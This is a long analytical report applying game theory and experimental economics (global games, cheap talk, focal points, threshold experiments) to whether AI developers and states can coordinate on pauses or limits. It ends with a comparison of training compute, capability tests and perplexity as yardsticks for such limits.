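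*Global Games*, a survey by Morris and Shin (2000), considers cases where complying is worthwhile for any party that believes with probability at least p that the others will comply. If it is common p-belief that the payoffs have this form, there is an equilibrium in which everyone complies. For the two developers with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, common 2/3-belief is enough. The result guarantees only that this equilibrium exists, so the developers could still race.

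Common p-belief requires confidence in a combination of beliefs, which is stronger than confidence in each one separately. A might be 90% sure that B believes in the danger and 90% sure that B expects A to believe in it, but only 80% sure that both are true. In *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, Morris (1999) constructs cases in which every chain of the form "A thinks it likely that B thinks it likely that A thinks…", taken separately, almost always holds at 99%, yet the fact is never even common 51%-belief. Whether compliance can be an equilibrium depends on the stronger condition, common p-belief.

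Below one half, the difficulty largely disappears. Morris uses a result that he proved with Atsushi Kajii about events of the form "both parties have seen the evidence", where each party knows whether it has seen the evidence itself. If such an event has probability P, and r is less than one half, the event is common r-belief with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − P)(1 − r) / (1 − 2r).

Suppose there is a 95% chance that both developers have seen the evidence of danger. If the required confidence is 11%, there is at least a 94% chance that the necessary common belief exists, whatever each developer knows about the other's information. If the required confidence is 40%, that minimum falls to 85%. As the required confidence approaches 50%, the guarantee disappears, and whether the common belief exists depends on how the developers learned what they know.

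Delays cause a separate problem that is easier to solve. Halpern and Moses showed that a message can fail to create common knowledge even if it is certain to arrive. Suppose it takes either one or two seconds, and B doesn't know when A sent it. After two seconds, A knows that B has it. But B may have received it only at that moment, in which case B can't rule out that A sent it one second earlier and isn't yet sure it arrived. So A doesn't yet know that B knows that A knows. That level takes another second, as does each level after it, so the chain is never complete. Taken literally, this means that nothing people say in a video call ever becomes common knowledge, because the delay varies slightly.

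Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, remove this oddity with a new definition that ties what each party knows to an event instead of a time on the clock. When A sends a message, A knows that B, on receiving it, will know that A knew its content when sending it, and so on. In their version of the two generals problem, one general learns around noon that conditions will be good for an attack at sundown. She sends an emissary who is certain to arrive within two hours, and each general needs an hour to prepare. They have no common knowledge before sundown under the old definition, but under the new one they have it in time to act on it, with one general preparing when the emissary leaves and the other when he arrives.

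A notice of a restriction can therefore reach some laboratories days late and still work, provided everyone is sure it will reach them in time. As Gonczarowski and Moses point out, the new definition doesn't help in Rubinstein's game, because the developers there doubt whether a message arrived at all.

### When the parties see slightly different evidence

In the email game, only one developer discovers the danger. More realistically, both would study the technology and reach slightly different estimates. Economists call this a global game, in which the payoffs depend on an unknown quantity that each player observes with its own small error.

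Morris and Shin use an investment example that works just as well for a pause. Let θ be what each of two developers gains by stopping if the other stops too, and suppose θ is higher when the technology is more dangerous. A developer that stops alone gets θ − 1, and a developer that races gets 0. Whatever the other does, racing is better if θ is below 0, and stopping is better if θ is above 1. If θ is between 0 and 1, they are in an assurance game, and if both knew θ exactly, they could end up either both stopping or both racing.

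Now suppose that each developer's estimate of θ has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A developer whose estimate is below 0 races. A developer whose estimate is 0.05 wants both to stop, but there is a 36% chance that the other's estimate is below 0. Stopping is therefore worth at most 0.05 − 0.36, which is negative, so it races too. The same is true for every estimate up to about 0.15. But if everyone with an estimate below 0.15 races, then those with estimates up to 0.25 should race too, then those up to 0.31, and then those up to 0.36. This cutoff keeps rising toward 0.5 but never passes it.

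The reasoning also works from the other end. A developer with an estimate above 1 stops, which makes stopping worthwhile at any estimate above 0.85. That in turn makes it worthwhile above 0.75, then above 0.69, and so on down to 0.5. The only outcome left is that each developer stops if its estimate is above 0.5 and races if it is below.

The dividing line falls at 0.5 because a developer whose estimate is exactly on the line thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it, and so sees a 50% chance that the other will stop. This is true however small the errors are, so more accurate research doesn't move the line. If the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.006 and both estimates are 0.4, both developers are at least 99% sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 99% sure that they are both that sure, and so on for ten levels. They still race, but they could stop if it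 were common knowledge that θ was above 0.2.

With general payoffs, a developer on the dividing line can expect (C + S) / 2 from complying and (T + R) / 2 from breaching. It complies if

C + S ≥ T + R.

This is the same as C − T ≥ R − S, the condition for complying to be risk-dominant. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) introduced these games in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* and proved that the result holds generally when two players have two choices each. As the errors shrink toward zero, ruling out bad choices step by step leaves each player only the risk-dominant one.

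The payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0 fail the test because 4 + 0 is less than 3 + 2, so developers race if their evidence differs even slightly. If S rises from 0 to 1.5, the sums become 5.5 and 5, and the payoffs pass. The confidence a developer needs that others will comply then falls from 67% to 33%. S might rise if a developer that stopped alone could catch up quickly, or if others had agreed to compensate it. Raising C by 1.5, or lowering T or R by 1.5, would also be enough.

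The test gives a less hopeful result than before when applied to Roussel and colleagues' model of pausing and racing. For evenly matched states, with the same values as before, joint pausing is an equilibrium once L, the loss from a catastrophe, passes about 1.6, but C + S reaches T + R only when L is about 2.9. Small differences in the states' estimates of L are enough to make both race when L is between 1.6 and 2.9, and lead both to pause when L is between 2.9 and 8.9.

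That second effect requires some level of danger at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. If pausing means a complete stop, no such level exists, so only the fear of racing can spread. Racing is then the only possible outcome until L reaches about 5.2, and above that either outcome is possible. The argument also assumes that the states rely mainly on their own research, since accurate public information can restore both equilibria.

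The test is much harder to pass when there are more parties. Morris and Shin show that when there are many players, each should act as if the share of others who comply were equally likely to be anything from none to all. Suppose there are eleven developers, and complying is the better choice only if all of them comply. A developer on the dividing line considers every number of compliers among the other ten, from zero to ten, equally likely, so it sees a 1 in 11 chance, or 9%, that all ten will comply. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, that chance would have to be 67% for it to comply.

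### A laboratory test

Heinemann and colleagues tested the theory on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. They were studying currency attacks, in which a speculator profits only if enough others join in, but described the choice to the students in neutral terms. In each situation, 15 people chose between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option paid a guaranteed 20 points in one half of a session and 50 in the other. The risky option paid an amount Y, drawn at random between 10 and 90, if enough people chose it, and nothing otherwise. Choosing the risky option is like complying with a restriction, because both are worthwhile only if enough others do the same.

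The number of people needed fell as Y rose. When Y was 50, for example, an easier version of the game required 5 of the 15 people and a harder one required 8. In 13 sessions, everyone saw Y. In the other 12, each person saw only a private hint that was within 10 points of Y. Each half of a session had eight rounds of ten situations, and after each round the students learned how many people had chosen the risky option.

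Nearly everyone settled on a value of Y or the hint above which they chose the risky option. If the students had trusted each other completely, the risky option would have succeeded whenever it paid more than the safe one. If they had considered only the worst case, they would have chosen it only when Y was above 73 or 76, where one person was enough for it to succeed. The theory of global games predicts a threshold between these two. The table gives the predicted values of Y above which the risky option should succeed, and the average value above which it did.

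| Version | Complete trust | Global games | Observed, everyone saw Y | Observed, private hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe payoff 20, easier | 20 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 29.4 |
| Safe payoff 20, harder | 20 | 44.0 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| Safe payoff 50, easier | 50 | 60.0 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Safe payoff 50, harder | 50 | 64.0 | 52.8 | 54.7 |

As the theory predicts, people took the risk less readily when the safe option paid more and when success needed more people. But in most versions they were more willing to take it than the theory predicts, and with a safe payoff of 50 they came close to complete trust. The table's results for the easier version are less certain because only two sessions of each kind used it.

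Private information had a small effect. When everyone saw Y, the switching point was about 2.5 points lower, so the risky option succeeded in about 3% more of the possible situations. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), likewise reports only small differences between the two conditions, with behaviour closer to the theory when information was private. It also reports that joint action was about equally predictable in both, although in theory shared information allows more than one outcome.

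This is encouraging for restrictions, but the students had advantages that developers would lack. They faced the same group of people 160 times, for stakes of about 20 euros, and could see after each round whether trusting the others had worked. Parties to a restriction may get only one attempt. Other experiments that Heinemann and colleagues describe were less encouraging. In one, by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, participants ended up making the risk-dominant choice, which was also the most cautious one, whether their information was shared or private. In another series, pairs reached the best joint outcome even in unfavourable conditions, but groups of 14 to 16 did so only if they had already coordinated successfully in another version of the game.

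### Fear of a committed racer

The developers in a global game are unsure how dangerous the technology is, and they may also be unsure about each other's motives. Schelling gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or thinks the other expects him to.

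*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) turned this example into a model of two countries that must each decide whether to acquire new weapons. The model applies equally to two developers deciding whether to breach a restriction. Breaching reduces a developer's payoff by c, which might include money, the risk of an accident or a bad conscience, and each developer knows only its own c. Each gets 0 if both comply and −c if both breach. If only one breaches, it gets μ − c, where μ is a small advantage, and the other gets −d, where d is larger than any possible c.

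A developer whose c is below μ is a committed racer, who breaches whatever the other developer does. Every other developer is in an assurance game and wants a joint pause. If d is 10, μ is 0.1, and c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8, only one developer in 80 is a committed racer, and there is a 97.5% chance that neither of the two developers is one.

They race all the same. A developer that sees a probability p of the other breaching should breach if its own c is below

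pd + (1 − p)μ.

With p at 1.25%, the share of committed racers, this comes to 0.22. So developers with a cost between 0.1 and 0.22, who would have liked to comply, breach as a precaution. That raises the share of developers who breach to 2.8%, so those with costs up to 0.38 now have reason to breach as well. The share rises to 4.7%, then 7.1%, and reaches about half after ten steps. After fourteen steps every developer breaches, so the only equilibrium is one in which a race is certain.

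The fear affects even developers who comfortably pass the risk-dominance test. If the cost c is 7 for both, C + S is −10 and T + R is −13.9, so each needs to be only 30% sure that the other will stop. They could easily agree to stop if they knew each other's costs, but neither does, so both race.

Baliga and Sjöström give an exact condition for this to happen however small μ is. Let F(c) be the share of developers whose cost is c or less. Everyone races if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible c, which means that enough developers must have low costs for fear to spread to those with higher costs. Suppose instead that one developer in 80 is a committed racer and all the others have costs between 4 and 8. The committed racers make breaching worthwhile for anyone with a cost below 0.22, but nobody else has a cost that low, so the fear doesn't spread and all the other developers can comply.

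A few fanatics therefore threaten a restriction less than a continuous range of developers between the fanatics and the rest. The fear also depends on each developer doubting the other's motives. If it is common knowledge that one developer has little wish to race, both can usually comply.

Talking can help too, which is surprising, because every developer wants the other to comply, including those who plan to breach. If all of them would promise to comply, a promise conveys nothing. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which messages do carry information, even though nothing forces anyone to tell the truth. Before choosing, each developer announces either "dove" or "hawk", and what it says depends on its cost:

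- Developers with high costs say "dove" and comply if the other says it too. They accept a small risk that the other is lying.
- Developers with very low costs, including the committed racers, also say "dove", but then breach. They want the other to stop.
- Developers with costs slightly above those say "hawk". If the other also says "hawk", both comply. If the other says "dove", both breach.

The hawks are the developers who most want to do whatever the other does. Saying "hawk" lowers their chance of a joint pause, but they always know what the other developer will do. Their announcement also removes them from the group that says "dove", which leaves a gap between the liars and the sincere doves. Fear can't spread across this gap, so the sincere doves can trust each other.

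In the numerical example, the liars are developers with costs below about 1.2, who make up 15% of the total. The hawks, with costs between 1.2 and 1.7, make up less than 7%, and the rest are sincere doves. A joint pause never happens without talk, but with it both developers comply 62% of the time, one breaches alone 23% of the time and both breach 15% of the time. If μ is only 0.001, so that one developer in 8,000 is a committed racer, both comply 95% of the time. These results come from only one of several equilibria. In another, both comply only about half the time even when committed racers are extremely rare, and there is always one in which each developer ignores what the other says.

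Talk works here only because nearly all the developers are in an assurance game. Even then, some sincere doves will stop alone. Any equilibrium with some chance of a joint pause has this flaw, because a committed racer will never give a warning that would lead the other side to race. Baliga and Sjöström's example of a false dove is Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British fleet and did not intend to keep to the limit.

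## What a public announcement changes

Suppose a government announces a one-year pause with no penalty for breaching it. The two developers' payoffs are still 4, 3, 2 and 0, so the announcement can affect what they do only by changing p, the probability each assigns to the other complying. A developer that needs to be 67% sure of the other's compliance before it stops will stop if the announcement raises p from 50% to 80%.

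There are reasons to think the announcement would raise p. It singles out one of the two equilibria, both developers hear it, and each knows that the other has heard it. Private letters could specify the same equilibrium, but A would not know whether B had received one. A televised report on the technology's dangers would be just as public, but each developer would have to guess whether the other took it as a reason to stop or to finish first.

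### Focal points

A focal point is an outcome that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He had asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A library or a bar would have worked as well, but the students expected the stranger to think of the station too.

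Schelling also asked people to name one side of a coin, with a prize if a partner named the same side, and 31 of 44 (70%) said heads. When he asked people to claim shares of $100, paid only if the two claims totaled $100 or less, 36 of 40 (90%) claimed $50. For a developer that needed to be 67% sure of the other, the first level of agreement would be barely enough and the second more than enough. But unlike Schelling's respondents, a developer has a safe alternative to guessing what the other will do, since racing guarantees it at least 2 points.

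An announcement can make an outcome stand out when it otherwise would not. *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) gives the example of a country where drivers have not settled on a side of the road. The state could create a convention without fines, just by proclaiming "Drive on the right", because any driver who expects the others to keep right will want to keep right too.

A public message can influence people's choices even when it is unrelated to those choices. In *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2017), players in a coordination game came to follow random public signals that had no bearing on their payoffs. The public signals had less influence when players also received private ones. A government's announcement might similarly lose influence if each developer had its own informants on the other's plans.

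### Why it matters who else is listening

The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies create common knowledge. People at a coronation learn who the ruler is and see everyone else learning it too. Chwe uses this idea to explain some features of rituals. People who sit in a circle facing inward can see that the others are paying attention, and someone who hears a phrase repeated can be more confident that nobody missed it.

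Chwe applies the same reasoning to advertising. A new type of computer is more useful if many other people buy it, so its maker has a reason to pay extra for a commercial during the Super Bowl, when every viewer knows that millions of others are watching. A series of commercials on less popular programmes could reach as many people, but those viewers wouldn't know that millions of others had seen them too. This suggests that ten closed briefings about a restriction are a poor substitute for one press conference, even if the same people hear the same words.

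*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people's willingness to work together depends on what they know about each other's knowledge. Four experiments with 1,033 participants paired people as a butcher and a baker. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small but certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. On days when working together would pay more, some participants learned only that fact. Others also learned that their partner knew it, and a third group learned that their partner knew that they knew. In the last condition, a loudspeaker announced the news to everyone.

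Thomas told the Harvard Gazette (*Understanding common knowledge*, 2015) that about 15% of people tried to work together when they had only private knowledge, about 50% when they had shared knowledge and 85% when they had common knowledge. Changing the payoffs or the number of people did little to raise the 15% figure. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, an account of a 2016 talk by Thomas's co-author Steven Pinker, gives slightly different figures of about 10%, just under half and about 90%.

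If developers responded in the same way, the loudspeaker would determine the outcome, because 50% is below the required confidence of 67% and 85% is above it. But a developer would face far higher stakes than someone playing a baker online.

The participants may not have been thinking about each other's beliefs at all. De Freitas and colleagues point out that a public event might prompt people to act together without reasoning about one another, as corals do when they release their eggs and sperm at the full moon. For a restriction, the explanation may not matter much, provided each developer expects the other to respond in the same way.

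Coordination is harder in a larger group. In a game that John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil studied in 1990, each player picks a number from 1 to 7, and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest number in the group. Each player gets $1.30 if all pick 7 and $0.70 if all pick 1, but someone who picks 7 when another player picks 1 gets only $0.10. In a group of 15, a player choosing between 7 and 1 should pick 7 only if there is at least a 50% chance that all 14 others will. If the others decide independently, the player has to be about 95% sure of each one. Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds each, and the lowest number never stayed above 1 for more than three rounds in any group.

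Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher (2009) tried to solve this problem with advice. In *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, people played the game and then left written advice for their replacements in the next group. Some newcomers saw only their own predecessor's advice. Others received everyone's advice on paper, and in a third condition the experimenter also read it aloud. Advice worked best at getting groups to the most profitable outcome when it was public and common knowledge. Hearing the advice read aloud let people know that everyone else had received it too, though it added no information about the game beyond what was on the paper.

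### Mistaking shared knowledge for common knowledge

People can also believe they have common knowledge when they do not. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) had 802 people play a game about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, the best outcome is that they meet in the canteen, and the second best is that both go to their offices. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later should go to the office. The worst outcome is that one goes to the canteen and the other to the office.

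A player who arrives at 8:50 has a reason to go to the office, because the other player may arrive at 9:00. A player who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time for coffee, but the other may arrive at 8:50 and so have a reason to go to the office. The same reasoning applies to 8:30, 8:20 and every earlier time. The only plan that rules out a mismatch is for both players always to go to the office.

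Players started with $10 and lost some of it each round, depending on the outcome and on how certain they said they were of the other player's choice. Two players who always went to the office and said they were very certain would each have kept $9.80 after ten rounds. A single mismatch could cost a very certain player $9.21. The 680 people who played online kept $2.36 on average, and 53% lost everything. The other 122 participants were students, who played up to 30 rounds without real money and did only slightly better.

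Across all participants, about 90% of those who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. These shares hardly changed as people gained experience. Afterwards, the researchers asked what arrival time the two colleagues could have agreed on as early enough for it to be safe to go to the canteen. Fewer than 4% correctly answered that there was no such time. When asked about arriving at 8:10, 89% said it would be common knowledge that both colleagues were in time, although some may have understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

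Going to the canteen was often sensible, given how everyone else played. Someone who arrived at 8:40 had about a 70% chance of finding the other player there, which made the canteen a better choice than the office. The expensive mistake was being nearly certain that the other would be there. De Freitas and colleagues found a milder form of this overconfidence. In one of their studies, 23% of participants thought an endless chain of "she knows that he knows" was justified when only one of the two people knew what the other had seen. Two of the paper's three authors made a similar mistake when designing the second study, and the third caught it.

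Developers that have exchanged private assurances may likewise feel as sure of each other as if they had made their promises together in public. This confidence helps a restriction as long as they all share it. It becomes dangerous when one of them has a specific reason for doubt, as the player arriving at 8:50 did, and the others don't know it. In the canteen game, a public announcement that both colleagues had arrived before 9:00 would have removed the problem, whatever their exact arrival times.

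### Laws as announcements

Economists usually assume that a law changes behaviour through its penalties. McAdams argues that it can also do so by creating a focal point, which changes what people expect each other to do. Governments are well placed to do this because their laws are widely publicised, no other body issues competing ones, and their officials may have a reputation for being trustworthy. McAdams doesn't claim that this effect is larger than that of penalties, and accepts that private organisations can create focal points too.

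The theory also covers people whose interests partly conflict. A smoker and a non-smoker in a waiting room each want their own way, but both may prefer to give in rather than quarrel. If custom favours smokers, the non-smoker keeps quiet. A smoking ban can reverse this even if the police never come, because the smoker now expects a complaint and the non-smoker expects the smoker to back down.

McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tested this in the laboratory with the game of Chicken, in which each of two players wants the other to back down but both do worst if neither backs down. When players received a message highlighting one of the equilibria before they chose, that outcome tended to occur. This happened even when an openly random device picked the message, so a message can have some effect without a speaker's authority. Authority still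 helps, because messages from another participant had more influence than those from the device only when the researchers had chosen that participant on merit.

McAdams and Nadler acknowledge in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2008) that this effect is very hard to measure outside the laboratory, since real laws usually come with penalties and some moral authority. In one of the paper's experiments, a legal rule about a property dispute increased compliance only if the parties had some interest in coordinating. The theory predicts this, since changing expectations alone achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

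A penalty is the obvious remedy. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 5, 2 and 0, a fine of 1.5 for any developer that breaches lowers the payoff from breaching alone (T) to 3.5 and the payoff when both breach (R) to 0.5. This turns the game into an assurance game, in which a developer does better by complying if it is more than 50% confident that the other will comply.

But officials have to impose the fine, and in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), the economist Kaushik Basu objects to models that treat them as machines for carrying out the law. Inspectors, police officers and judges are players too, with their own payoffs. A new statute doesn't change what anyone can do or what follows from any combination of their choices.

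Suppose an inspector loses 1 point by confronting a powerful developer and 3 points if her superior dismisses her for failing to. The superior will dismiss her only if he expects his own superiors to support him. She confronts the developer if everyone expects officials to enforce the restriction, but does nothing and keeps her job if everyone expects them to ignore it. Both outcomes are equilibria with or without the law. Basu concludes that a law can bring about only what was already possible without it, and that it does so by changing what people, including officials, expect of each other.

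This helps explain why officials enforce a rule in one country and ignore nearly the same rule in another, but it doesn't predict which will happen. In a review of McAdams's later book *The Expressive Powers of Law*, the legal scholar Eric Posner makes a similar complaint about earlier game-theoretic models of social norms, which he says seemed able to explain too much. They are better at showing that cooperation is consistent with rationality than at showing that rational people will cooperate.

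In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017), Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson model a society in which the authorities detect many offenders only because somebody reports them, and people who obey the law have more reason to report than people who break it. In this model, a law that departs too far from what people already do creates many offenders at once, so reports become rare and breaking the law becomes safer for everyone.

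Suppose that a laboratory gains 1 point by breaching a restriction and is fined 3 points if a partner laboratory reports it. Only laboratories that comply will report others. If 20% of them comply, the average fine for a breach is 0.6 points, which is less than the gain, so compliance is likely to fall further. If 60% comply, the average fine is 1.8 points, which is more than the gain, so the rest have a reason to comply too. A strict ban on work that most laboratories are already doing may start with too little compliance to sustain itself, while a milder rule that most of them already meet starts with enough. Acemoglu and Jackson find that tightening the milder rule gradually can then succeed where a sudden change would backfire.

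### What a promise proves

When the developers themselves announce that they will stop, each has something to gain if the other believes it. Aumann based an objection on this in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). Suppose that A promises B to stop, with the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0:

- If A plans to comply, it gets 4 if B complies and 0 if B races.
- If A plans to race, it gets 3 if B complies and 2 if B races.

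A therefore makes the promise whether or not it plans to stop, so the promise gives B no evidence about A's plans. If B thought A had a 50% chance of stopping before the promise, it should think the same afterwards, and race. The same objection applies to the AI companies' statements in 2026 about slowing down.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin replied in *Cheap Talk* (1996), the economists' term for messages that are free to send and not binding. They call a promise self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. In the assurance game, a promise to comply is self-committing, because if B believes A and stops, A gets 4 by stopping too and only 3 by racing. It is not self-signalling, for the reason Aumann gave. In the prisoner's dilemma the promise is neither,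 since A would get 5 by breaking it and 4 by keeping it.

Farrell and Rabin take Aumann's argument seriously but still expect talk to help. The argument is most convincing if A decided to race before speaking. If A is undecided, it has little reason to promise and then race, because racing is the better choice only if B races, and B is unlikely to race if it believes the promise. Laboratory results partly support both sides. Gary Charness (2000) found that messages were quite effective when players sent them before choosing, and less so when players chose first. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton (2001) found that messages helped less in a game like Aumann's than in one where players had no reason to mislead each other.

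A promise to comply would be self-signalling if R were above T, meaning that a developer that planned to race would prefer the other to race too. This is unlikely, because a race is usually easier to win without a rival. R is below T even in Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, where R is 1 and T is 2, although a developer there needs to be only 11% sure that the other's promise is sincere for complying to be the better choice.

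A small penalty for lying can achieve the same thing. With the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, a developer that plans to race gains at most 1 point by persuading the other to stop. If it would lose more than 1 point by breaking a public promise, perhaps because customers or staff would leave, it does better to say nothing. A promise is then evidence of sincerity, and a developer that keeps its promise never incurs the penalty. Making a promise conditional on the other developer's promise changes what the speaker risks, but a developer that intends to lie can accept that condition too.

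### Announcements that backfire

An announcement can also change what developers believe about the technology. McAdams's second theory of how laws influence behaviour without penalties is that they reveal what lawmakers know about the costs and benefits of what they regulate. Developers may therefore conclude from a restriction that the technology is more dangerous than they thought, which makes stopping more attractive, but they may also conclude that the technology works.

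Suppose that two developers think a technology is equally likely to be practical or a dead end. Racing alone is worth 5 if it is practical and 1 if it is not, so T is 3 on average. If mutual restraint (C) is worth 4, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0 in both cases, this is the usual assurance game. Now suppose that the government is four times as likely to announce a restriction if its own experts have found the technology practical than if they have found it a dead end. When the developers hear the announcement, they should raise their estimate of the probability that the technology is practical to 80%. T then rises to 4.2, which is above C, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

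Restricting information can have the same effect without any announcement. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project.

A public appeal can also reveal how few parties are complying. With the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, a developer that believes 80% of the others have stopped should stop too. If a government then tries to shame the rest by announcing that only 60% have stopped, the developer can expect 2.4 from complying and 2.6 from breaching, and it knows all the others have made the same calculation. An announcement of 70% would have kept compliance worthwhile, and would have increased compliance if developers had previously believed the figure was 50%.

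Robert Cialdini and colleagues saw something similar at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors were taking pieces of fossilised wood. The researchers put marked pieces along the paths and tried different signs. Visitors took 7.9% of the pieces when the researchers used a sign to lament that many past visitors had removed wood, and 1.7% when they used one simply to ask people not to take any. The comparison is loose, because visitors who take wood don't depend on each other the way developers do. Still, a government that finds low compliance may do better to approach the holdouts privately before it publishes the figure. It cannot do this every time, because if it publishes only good figures, developers will learn to infer low compliance when it publishes nothing.

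## Where the line is drawn and how certain the danger is

So far in this report, complying has meant stopping completely. Many proposed restrictions would allow some work and forbid the rest, so the parties also have to agree on where the limit lies. Suppose A is 80% sure that B intends to comply, and 80% sure that B understands the limit the same way A does. If these two things are independent, A can be only 64% sure that B will do what A regards as complying. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, A needs to be 67% sure in order to comply, so it races. If A were 95% sure that they understood the limit the same way, it would be 76% sure that B would comply in A's sense, and A would comply too.

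### Why "none" is easier to agree on than "some"

Schelling's example in *The Strategy of Conflict* is poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War had but did not use on the battlefield. A 1925 treaty already banned it, but Schelling considered the wartime restraint largely tacit. Each side could guess that the other had the rule "no gas" in mind, whereas "some gas" could have meant gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. Schelling accepted that one of these rules might have made more sense, but neither side could have known which one the other would choose, and a failed first attempt might have ruined the chance of any limit.

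A limit of zero is also easier to apply. If the limit had been 100 tonnes of gas a month, an army that used 105 could have blamed a counting error, and one that wanted to use 120 could have argued that 100 was arbitrary.

Parties that can negotiate have less need for a limit that stands out, because they can write one down. Drivers can follow a speed limit of 50 because their speedometers all show nearly the same thing. But someone still has to choose the number, and round numbers only narrow the choice. The United States and the European Union both chose powers of ten for AI training, but their limits differ by a factor of ten. An American executive order of 2023 set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25.

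### When nobody knows where the danger begins

If everyone knew that a technology became catastrophic at a certain level, that knowledge could settle where the limit should be. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether such knowledge helps people cooperate.

Students in groups of ten could each contribute up to 20 chips toward avoiding a catastrophe. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

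In one version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. If each player contributes 15, which costs €6, the group just reaches it. A player who then withholds one chip saves €1 but loses €15.05, so nobody has a reason to cut back. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, because one player's 20 chips can't reach 150, so the group is in an assurance game. If a player expects the others to contribute either 15 each or nothing, the player should contribute 15 when the chance of the others contributing is at least 35%.

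In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, so each chip above 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, each player gains €0.20 from the chip and the group gains €2, so the group does best by contributing all 200. But a chip that costs €1 loses its buyer money whatever the others do. Players will therefore buy at most the cheap chips, which can only bring the group to 100. Catastrophe is still certain at that point, so the cheap chips aren't worth buying either. The only equilibrium is that nobody contributes, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

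The results closely matched the theory. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. When players knew only the range, cooperation collapsed and catastrophe became almost inevitable. Players in those groups proposed more than they pledged and pledged more than they contributed.

Barrett and Dannenberg also found that, with the threshold at 150, groups did about as well when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 as when they knew it would be €15. Even the smallest possible loss was greater than the €6 a player could save by contributing nothing. A restriction can therefore work despite wide disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be, provided every plausible loss outweighs the gain from breaking it. Doubt about where the danger begins is more harmful, because each party can hope its own small excess will make no difference.

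In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg progressively narrowed the range in which the threshold could lie. As the range shrinks, a single chip is more likely to decide whether the group reaches the threshold. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, a chip in that range is worth €0.80 to its buyer, less than it costs. Between 145 and 155, it is worth €1.55. With these payoffs, the dividing line is a range about 16 chips wide. Groups facing a wider range almost always contributed too little to prevent the catastrophe, while those facing a narrower one often prevented it. Research that halves the uncertainty may therefore fail to change behaviour if the remaining range is still too wide.

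The players were students playing for small sums, and they all knew the same range. Parties with their own private estimates of the danger would also face the problem of small doubts described earlier. But comparing the versions still gives strong evidence about the mechanism, because little differed between them except what the players knew about the threshold.

For AI, the range of possible thresholds is wide, and people disagree about whether a single threshold exists. Parties can still agree on a limit of their own, but a developer that slightly exceeds it suffers only if others notice and respond. The main advantage of the experiment's 150-chip threshold was that a player who fell one chip short lost €15 automatically.

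### What to measure

A limit on AI needs a yardstick, a quantity that rises or falls as systems become more dangerous. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, the results of capability tests, and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A good yardstick would be observable by outsiders, hard to game and closely related to the danger. None of the candidates does well on all three criteria.

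| Yardstick | Can outsiders observe it? | Is it hard to game? | Does it track the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly, because data centres are visible but individual training runs are not | Fairly, if the limit covers all of a developer's computing | Poorly, because training methods improve |
| Evaluated capabilities | Only with access to the model | Not if the developer runs the tests | Best of the three, until models outgrow the tests |
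| Perplexity | Only with access to the model and a shared set of texts | Not without expert auditors | Partly, because it leaves out later training |

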